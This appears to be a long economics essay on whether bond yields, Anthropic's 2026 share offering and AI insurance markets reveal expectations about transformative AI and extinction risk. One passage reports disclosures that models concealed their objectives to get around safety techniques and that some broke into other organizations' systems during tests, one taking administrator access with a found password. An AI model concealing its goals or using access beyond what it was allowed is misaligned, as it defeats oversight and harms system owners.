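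Long-term interest rates in 2022 were evidence about AI only if investors knew something about it. Chow and colleagues defend their trust in markets by citing the stock market's reaction to the Challenger explosion and Alchian's study of lithium stocks, but traders in those cases did not have to predict anything years ahead. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) show in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that Americans rarely searched Google for "artificial intelligence" before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Investors may have been better informed than the public, but 2022 rates probably reflected little dispersed knowledge about how fast AI would improve.

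### Growth, death and saving in the data

Chow and colleagues checked whether expected growth raises real rates by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Few countries have issued such bonds for long, and the United States began only in 1997, so the researchers also used ordinary bonds from a larger group of countries, subtracting forecast inflation from the yields.

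Real rates tended to rise with growth forecasts, by between 0.2 and 1 percentage points for each one-point rise in expected growth, with an average of about 0.5. At that average, if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30%, the rate would rise by about 15 points, which would still be unmistakable. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in rates. The main results also exclude cases where forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, though including them leaves most of the results intact. Because the pattern was found in such small changes, it may not hold for a change of 28 points.

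Higher real rates also preceded faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but the periods overlap heavily. The American data start in 1999, so they contain only one complete, non-overlapping 20-year period. The 2023 paper announces a patent-based test of causation but reports no results from it. In a June 2026 version, which Andrews and Farboodi summarize, medium-term real rates again rise with both expected and actual growth, whereas earlier research mostly found a weak or negative relationship.

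The evidence on extinction is much thinner because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study, Malawians who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

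The Malawian studies are good evidence that people save more when they expect to live longer. It is less clear how far this applies to extinction, because someone who expects to die young may still save for children who will outlive her. The Cold War surveys described earlier are more relevant to extinction, and they found that people who feared nuclear war saved less. (The 2023 paper reports this result backwards, but the January post reports it correctly.) Neither the Malawian studies nor the surveys measured interest rates.

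### Bond yields when new models came out

Investors have heard a great deal about AI since 2022, so recent changes in interest rates should be more informative than the level of rates was in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that signs of faster progress should push yields up. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models.

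Thirty dates is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bonds in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether the falls could be chance. First, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were releases, and measured how yields moved around them. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the releases no longer lined up with the yields they might have affected.

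They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI became earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a movement in interest rates at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of maturities they tested.

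| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15% |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 30 | 4% | 12% |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

Yields fell around the releases that impressed forecasters and changed little around the others. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. In the longer window, this pattern was weak enough to be due to chance. The main result can also lose statistical significance when particular sets of two or three releases are excluded. One of the release dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond yields for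 reasons unrelated to AI.

Christensen and Rudebusch looked at only three days around each of 26 releases, so other news was less likely to affect their results. They studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Summed over the releases, their four estimates of this rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Two studies with different windows have now found changes in the same direction, although they share most of their dates.

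People have drawn opposite conclusions from these falls. The blog Marginal Revolution introduced a 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with the word "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases seem to move the prices of bonds that are not directly connected with AI.

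### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the formula r = ρ + g/σ, a lower interest rate has to come from a lower ρ or a lower g. On this reading, the releases made investors either less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk.

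Both totals are hard to believe. A yearly chance can't fall by 2.93 points unless it was at least that high, so investors in late 2022 would have had to see at least a 26% chance of an extreme event in the next decade, when most had only just heard of ChatGPT. It would also be odd for fear of extinction to fall mainly when AI was advancing faster than forecast. A 1.47-point loss of growth would be half or more of the US economy's recent growth rate.

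Andrews and Farboodi also compared the prices of ordinary government bonds with those of inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same day. The chance of extinction cancels out of relative prices, as the section on the Cuban missile crisis showed, yet the ratio changed around releases, at least for bonds with nine or more years to run. So a change in the fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

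Yields could also fall while investors' expectations of growth and extinction stayed the same. If the future becomes less predictable, people save more as a precaution. With V for the variance of growth, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

With σ = 1, increasing the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the real interest rate by about half a point. Andrews and Farboodi find little evidence that greater uncertainty about growth explains the falls in interest rates, though their estimate comes from a simplified model.

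AI could also make the economy richer but most savers poorer. Suppose shareholders now consume 40% of what the economy produces and everyone else consumes 60%. Next year, AI raises shareholders' consumption by 30% and cuts everyone else's by 1%, so total consumption grows by 11.4%. But if σ = 1 and impatience is 1%, everyone else would accept a real rate of 1% − 1% = 0%. If they set the price of bonds because shareholders can't borrow as much as they would like, interest rates fall even as the economy booms.

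In Maresca's 2026 model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of the work done by AI depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households compete to be rich by then, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Maresca regards the two papers as the ends of the theoretical range, according to Blockworks, a financial news company. Because that range is so wide, one can't infer much about AI from interest rates without already knowing who will benefit from it.

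The January 2023 post gives two replies to this objection. Rich people own most of the assets, so their wish to spend early should largely determine the interest rate, and growth of 30% a year is hardly possible unless nearly everyone benefits. The first reply depends on how easily rich people can borrow against future gains that may never come. The second is reasonable for growth of 30%, but less so for 11%.

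Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further explanations. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches people who save most of what they gain, which increases demand for safe investments. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue, making its bonds safer. The second explanation has less support, because the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

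Daniel Björkegren's 2026 study, which Andrews and Farboodi also describe, distinguished between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. One speculative explanation is that investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies' shareholders and open models to benefit many more people. The sample is small, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference holds up, it counts against any explanation in which all AI progress affects interest rates the same way.

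Some forms of growth may not make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth comes in different forms. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper concedes a related point about new goods. If AI produced a drug that added decades to people's lives, even very rich people might badly want more money. Growth of that kind could leave interest rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

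### Why real rates have risen since 2022

Real rates have gone up anyway. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years and 1.15 points above its level at the end of 2022. If the whole increase were due to AI, it would correspond in the model to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But 2.75% is almost exactly the rate the model predicts with no prospect of transformative AI.

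Halperin doesn't think investors have changed their minds. He says the rate is still within its historical range, and that markets are not pricing in growth of 30% in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even twenty. He attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also says the method is too crude to detect a rise in growth to about 5%, although such growth would be astonishing by American standards.

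Others do connect the rise with AI, often through investment. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises demand for loans regardless of what savers believe about the future. Halperin agrees that this borrowing is probably already pushing rates up, and mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, links rising borrowing costs to a surge in productivity and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. The economist Tyler Cowen had predicted that AI would raise real rates for a considerable period. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has modestly raised his long-run estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity.

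Heavy investment suggests that the companies and their lenders expect large profits. It's much weaker evidence that they expect growth of 30%, and it's no evidence of whether they fear extinction.

Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lowest points in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. To look for the causes, they added up how far the estimates moved in the three days around different kinds of news. Days with news about government budgets account for 0.23 percentage points of the rise. The estimates fell by 0.28 percentage points around AI releases and by 0.23 around Federal Reserve meetings, so by this measure neither AI nor monetary news explains any of the rise. Most of the rise also came between 2021 and 2023, and nearly two thirds of that period had passed when ChatGPT was released.

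This is good evidence that model releases didn't cause the rise, but AI could have contributed in other ways. Investors also learn about it from company earnings calls, rumours and their own use of it, as Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge, and this learning is hard to tie to particular dates. Reports of huge data centre projects, for example, could raise rates on days that the study doesn't include as AI news dates.

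Some officials and investors expect AI to lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Stephen Miran argue that AI will cut production costs enough for the central bank to keep rates lower without causing inflation. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that precautionary saving and better public finances could bring rates down in the medium term. There are also explanations for higher yields that don't involve AI. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025) suggest in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* that investors may again be worrying that governments won't repay their debts in full.

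### What a trader gains by foreseeing doom

Anyone who thinks that rates are too low can bet on them rising. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. A fund that held long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60%, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. Chow and colleagues thought it unlikely that traders would pass up so much money.

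A trader who foresees extinction has little to gain from betting that real interest rates will rise unless other investors come to share her view. Suppose she correctly sees a 10% chance that humanity dies out within ten years, while everybody else sees none. At a real rate of 2%, an inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $82, but she thinks it's worth $74. So she borrows one, sells it and invests the $82. If humanity survives and nobody else becomes worried, her $82 grows to the $100 she needs to replace the bond, and she loses only her fees. If humanity dies out, she no longer owes the bond, but she isn't alive to benefit. She makes her $8 only if other investors come to share her estimate while there is still time to trade. Meanwhile, she may lose money because rates fall for other reasons, as they easily could in a year as volatile as 2022.

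The January post acknowledges that prices would never correct if AI killed everyone overnight, but treats this as a rather specific scenario. The problem would also arise if the danger built up over several years, because the trader would profit only if other investors also became convinced of it.

She could instead borrow money and spend it, which doesn't depend on anybody else's opinion. In the post's example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. The last section described the practical difficulties of finding a lender, but at more moderate odds the gain is also tiny. Take someone with $500,000 to spend over ten years, who values an extra dollar half as much when she spends twice as much. Assume the interest rate just offsets her impatience, so without any danger she would spend $50,000 every year. If she sees a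 10% chance of extinction over the ten years, her best plan is to spend about $52,700 a year at first and $47,400 by the end. Changing her plan is worth as much to her as an extra $23 a year. Many people wouldn't bother for that, and if savers don't change their plans, the interest rate doesn't move.

A trader who foresees a boom is better placed to profit than one who foresees extinction, because she will be alive to collect, even if she needs the money less by then. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect an enormous boom than that they don't fear extinction. Still, someone who expects a boom may have more profitable options than betting against government bonds. Halperin observes that people in San Francisco are putting their careers and tens of billions of dollars into building AI.

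## Anthropic's share offering: how investors treat a disclosed extinction risk

Interest rates reflect everything that affects the economy, so the share price of a company that builds advanced AI should reveal more about AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, after warning buyers in writing that AI might endanger humanity.

American law requires a company to describe its business and risks in a filing before a share offering. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 26 October. Risks to the investment take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing by the rocket company SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

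ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the main warning, a single long sentence, in full. The warning describes concerns inside and outside the company that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. It gives no probability, but *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

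In more specific passages, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that four models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Details like these are close to what Hayek called knowledge of particular circumstances, and the public learned them without anyone having to trade on them.

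Two critics wanted the filing to say more about these risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems as mostly ordinary, and plays down the danger quite a lot. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. Chakravorti's complaint is really about securities law. Risk factors exist to tell buyers how they might lose money, so Anthropic presents even the possibility that AI outruns its safety measures as something that "could adversely affect our business".

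### Two weeks of trading

Investors paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares, which made this the largest share offering ever. Trading began on 19 November.

| Date in 2026 | | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Low | $73.85 |
| 3 December | Close, a record | $121.04 |

每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese business news report, puts the company's value at $1.57 trillion at a share price of $118.86. That implies about 13.2 billion shares, of which Anthropic and its existing owners had sold only about 7% in the offering. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives a value of more than $2 trillion at a lower price of $111.50, so its figure must include shares that the first one excludes.

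*Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, 2026) attributes the wild price swings partly to the small number of shares on sale. The price rose by 64% between 25 November and 3 December. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by one percentage point in that period, a $120 share would have lost about $1.20, and nobody could have noticed the drop amid such swings.

The filing did no obvious damage. Lim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* that stock markets rose when it came out. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell by about 4% around then, but in response to news that its revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months.

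None of this shows that investors had weighed the danger and found it small. Under the efficient market hypothesis, only new information moves a price, and Amodei's estimate was public long before the filing. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors' reaction when the warnings were new is a better test.

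### What analysts said in September

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. A colleague then put the chance above 10% (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026, *How do you price the end of the world?*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such estimates.

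In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Whether a company might end civilization doesn't necessarily come up in his meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries much more about an operational failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

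Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger was, if anything, good for sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. This is plausible for cyberattacks. It also means an AI company's shares could rise because the world had become more dangerous, so it would be a mistake to treat a high share price as a sign of safety.

Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so investors' reaction to the warnings can't be measured from its share price. Meta, which also develops AI, reached its highest share price in a year on 23 September, about two weeks after the warnings, according to a headline from 每日经济新闻. This is weak evidence of how investors reacted, because Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and its shares may have fallen after the warnings and then recovered.

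### How a 1% chance of extinction can raise a share price

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. It can take a step, such as letting its models train their successors with less supervision, that will make it worth 10% more if all goes well but adds a 1% chance of human extinction. The company is worth nothing to anybody after extinction, so its expected value becomes

0.99 × $1.1 trillion + 0.01 × $0 = $1.089 trillion

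The shareholders' expected gain is $89 billion, and the share price should rise by 8.9%. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, or one for about every $1,100 the shareholders gain.

More generally, if the step raises the company's value by a fraction G and adds a chance p of extinction, shareholders gain whenever

(1 − p)(1 + G) > 1

With G = 10%, they gain as long as p is below 9.1%.

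The threshold for society is far lower, even with generous assumptions about the benefits. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, so $100 billion for the company would imply $4.9 trillion for everyone else. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 8.2 billion lives are worth $82,000 trillion, so $5 trillion of benefits justifies an added extinction risk of at most about 1 in 16,000. At $1 million per life, the limit is about 1 in 1,600. Both limits leave out everyone who would have been born later and the lives that better medicine might save.

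If the step's chance of causing extinction is between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 11, it raises the share price but leaves the world worse off. This externality is unusual because the shareholders are among the victims, so one might expect their fear of dying to lower the price.

Investors' fear of extinction doesn't lower the share price, because selling the shares makes nobody safer. If the company plans a step that would raise the expected value of its shares by 8.9% but carries a 1% chance of extinction, a woman who owns $10,000 of the shares and values her life at $10 million stands to gain $890 and lose an expected $100,000. She should badly want the company not to take the step. But if she sells before the news, she still faces the 1% chance of extinction and gives up the $890. Every potential buyer is in the same position, so they will all pay up to 8.9% more.

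The chance of extinction lowers the share's gain only slightly, from 10% to 8.9%. Measured against a government bond, the share still gains the full 10%, because the chance of extinction cancels out of relative prices, as the section on the Cuban missile crisis showed.

Some investors might refuse to own the company on principle. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, who found that many institutions avoid alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares and that these shares earn higher returns. If enough investors avoided AI shares, the price would fall and the company would pay more to raise money. But the lower price would reflect how many investors disapproved rather than the likelihood of extinction.

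### Voting against the step

The woman with $10,000 of shares would do better to vote against the step than to sell, if her vote could decide the matter. It can't at Anthropic, where the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally choose a majority of the directors.

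Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, explains the difference this makes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors had a duty to sell, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

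Investors also have to accept that Anthropic has a lot of freedom. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic can largely decide how to measure its benefit to society, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when that benefit is costly. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. If a rival would take the dangerous step anyway, Anthropic's refusal would cost its shareholders money and may not make anyone safer.

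Investors have to guess what the directors would do. If they think there is a 50% chance that the directors will refuse the step in the example, the share price should rise by about 4.5% instead of 8.9%. A firmer commitment to safety would then lower the price, so a fall might be a good sign for people other than the investors.

Fear of extinction is most likely to lower the share price through politics. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some people expect talk of doom to backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. Suppose the September warnings raised the chance of a law that would cut an AI company's value by a fifth, and that this chance went from 10% to 15%. The company's shares should then fall by about 1%, even if no investor believes the warnings. Anthropic tells investors about a similar risk, that a serious accident at any leading AI company could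 bring sweeping regulation for all of them.

### AI news and share returns

There is some evidence that investors do care about AI policy. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI and its risks from 2016 to 2025, used a statistical model to sort them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to categories of harm from an MIT database. Four categories produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

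Shen then estimated how each company's shares tended to move on days with unexpectedly heavy news in each category. If investors dislike a risk and can't avoid it by diversifying, they should demand a higher return on the shares most exposed to it. Shen found a consistent pattern only for misinformation. After adjusting for other known influences, the shares that rose most with this kind of news beat those that rose least by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or about 6% to 7% a year.

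The direction is surprising because investors normally accept a lower return on shares that do well in bad times, since those shares act as insurance. If heavy news about misinformation meant bad times, the shares that rose with it should have earned less. Shen suggests that the peaks in this category came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Such news made the rules clearer, which helped companies that invest heavily.

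So the study probably detected uncertainty about regulation. The result could also be luck, because if none of four unrelated categories matters, there is still a 19% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test. Shen had argued that misinformation was the category most likely to matter, which counts against luck. The result also held in all 30 versions of the main test, but those versions mostly reuse the same news and shares.

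The study has no result on AI safety. The database has a category for system failures, including the most severe ones, but the articles didn't yield a usable measure for it. Even a usable measure couldn't have detected fear of extinction, because the method compares shares with one another, and extinction would make them all worthless. The method could detect fear of an AI disaster that ruined some companies and spared others. The data also end about eight months before Coxon's resignation.

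### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares might even reflect worry about AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), investors buy the shares as insurance. A worker who fears that AI will take her job can buy shares in AI companies, which will do well if that happens. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper, except for the preface, from an outline.

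A singularity in this model is a sudden leap in what AI can do. It makes the economy 50% larger but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.16 times as much to them as before (0.75^(−4)). AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level and other companies' to 1.2 times.

A one-year version shows how this affects prices. Suppose an AI share and an ordinary share will each pay $100 next year if there is no singularity, and the chance of a singularity is 1%. Ignoring interest and ordinary growth, the AI share is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $320 × 3.16, or about $109. Now suppose some singularities kill everyone.

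| Singularities that cause extinction | AI share | Ordinary share | Premium on the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $109.11 | $102.79 | 6.1% |
| Half | $104.06 | $100.90 | 3.1% |
| All | $99.00 | $99.00 | 0% |

The risk of extinction reduces the premium on AI shares because no investor would survive to benefit from the insurance they provide. In Chen's full model, the shares' advantage builds up over many years, and a 1% chance of a singularity roughly doubles their price relative to other shares with the same dividends.

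One can't infer the danger of extinction from the premium, though. The premium would shrink if investors became more afraid of extinction, but also if they became less afraid for their jobs. And optimism about profits would make AI shares expensive even if investors had neither fear. Chen's main evidence, that technology shares have become expensive, fits both job fears and optimism about profits.

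The premium also depends on most AI companies being privately held, which keeps ordinary people from buying enough of this insurance. Anthropic's offering slightly eased that shortage, and more offerings should shrink the premium even if AI remains just as dangerous. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) makes a simpler version of this point, that too many new shares may be coming to market.

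Chen says the paper's proposition about households that want to block AI development is wrong as written because it should have left out extinction. The table shows that the effect of extinction on the premium doesn't depend on that proposition.

### The case for ignoring the warning

Perhaps investors ignore extinction because it is very unlikely. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten humanity on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. Fortune (2026) faulted Coxon for issuing such a grave warning without enough evidence.

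The complaint about evidence is fair, because outsiders can't verify anything from a resignation letter, and a number like 10% is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Newport's argument looks weaker now, since AI's abilities have been growing very quickly. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed show that models can do serious things their developers didn't intend, though breaking into a few computer systems during a test falls far short of killing everyone.

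The step in the earlier example would be good for both the shareholders and the world if the sceptics are right and it adds a risk of one in a million. But if Amodei is right about the overall danger, some steps that please shareholders may be terrible for everyone. Investors can sensibly ignore extinction in either case because no choice of shares protects them from it, so we can learn very little from their indifference about which side is right.

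The share price also doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. If two investors agree about everything else, one who sees a 10% chance of extinction should value Anthropic at most 10% lower than one who sees no chance. That difference is smaller than the 13% fall in the share price between the first trade and the close on the first day of trading.

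## Insurance and liability for AI catastrophes

Anthropic's share price leaves out most of the harm its models might do to people who don't own the shares. The usual market remedy is liability, which requires whoever causes harm to compensate the victims. Developers who might be liable will want insurance, and insurers have a reason to study the danger because they would have to pay the claims. If this worked for AI catastrophes, premiums would reflect how dangerous well-informed people thought each developer was.

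### From a lawsuit to a premium

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments, and there is a 2% chance each year that it loses $1 million of other people's money. If the company isn't liable, it has little financial reason to prevent the loss. If it is liable, it would pay an average of $20,000 a year, and an insurer would charge at least that to take over the risk. Having a person approve large payments would cost $8,000 a year and cut the chance of a loss to 0.5%. The insurer could then lower the premium from $20,000 to $5,000, so the company would save $7,000 a year after paying for the approvals.

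The premium discount for careful companies is essential because, without it, insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

An insurer sees claims from thousands of clients, so it can also learn things that no single client knows. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise. Car insurers have funded a safety institute since 1959, and its crash tests influence how manufacturers design cars. The think tank LawAI argues that AI companies pay the full cost of their safety research while competitors get much of the benefit. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made them all safer.

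Insurance against hacking has a less encouraging record. Allen discusses a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security, and may have financed more attacks by reimbursing ransoms. Allen replies that these insurers had no shared data on incidents and couldn't see inside their clients' systems, and that governments could fix both problems for AI. Allen may be right, but then selling insurance doesn't produce much knowledge by itself.

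### A company can't pay more than it owns

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it lacks the money to pay what a court orders. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion safety measure would halve that chance.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $500 billion | $250 billion |
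| Expected payment by the developer | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm that nobody pays for | $490 billion | $245 billion |

The measure would prevent $250 billion of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $5 billion, so a developer that cares only about money won't pay $20 billion for it. Even $10 billion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because most of an AI company's value consists of hoped-for profits, which would probably vanish in the catastrophe.

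A developer has little financial reason to insure voluntarily against the full $50 trillion. The policy would cost at least $500 billion, while the developer's own expected loss without it is $10 billion. No insurer could pay a claim that large either.

An insurer could promise any sum if humanity went extinct and never have to pay it, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Its premiums would therefore include nothing for the risk of extinction, however high that risk was.

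### Losses that strike every policy at once

Insurance normally works because clients' accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells each of 10,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million if its AI system fails. If the failures are unrelated, the number of claims hardly varies, and the insurer needs only slightly more money than it expects to pay out. But if every client uses the same model and that model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion at once.

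The table shows the premium per policy if the insurer holds enough money to pay claims. In the unrelated case, this means enough for claims three standard deviations above average. The insurer's investors want the money they put up to earn an average of 10% a year above interest.

| Yearly chance of a claim | Premium if failures are unrelated | Premium if all clients fail together |
|---|---|---|
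| 1% | $10,300 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,100 | $91,800 |

When clients' failures are unrelated, the premium closely follows the chance of failure. When all clients fail together, a tenfold fall in that chance lowers the premium by only 8%, because nearly all of the premium covers the cost of keeping $10 billion idle. The premium then provides very little information about the chance of failure.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

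### Exclusions, small policies and unpriced cover

In 2025 and 2026, insurers mostly responded to AI by securing the right to exclude it from coverage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies (Carrier Management, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley went further for some other policies, excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client might lose its cover for a lawsuit just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

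Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Saini (2026) reports a warning from the head of the broker Marsh that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Some insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the client and pays if the AI system exceeds it. The premium should reflect knowledge about ordinary failures, since both sides can measure the error rate. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million if the client's AI agents meet a safety standard and pass outside tests every three months.

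The leading developers need far more. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, about six millionths of the $50 trillion in the example. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Anthropic says in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

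Catastrophic cover has no useful market price. Allen writes that no insurer has credibly priced the failure of one model across thousands of clients. The loss scenarios that insurers discuss in public are also much milder than those in Anthropic's filing. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL: a payment fraud using faked video or audio, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider.

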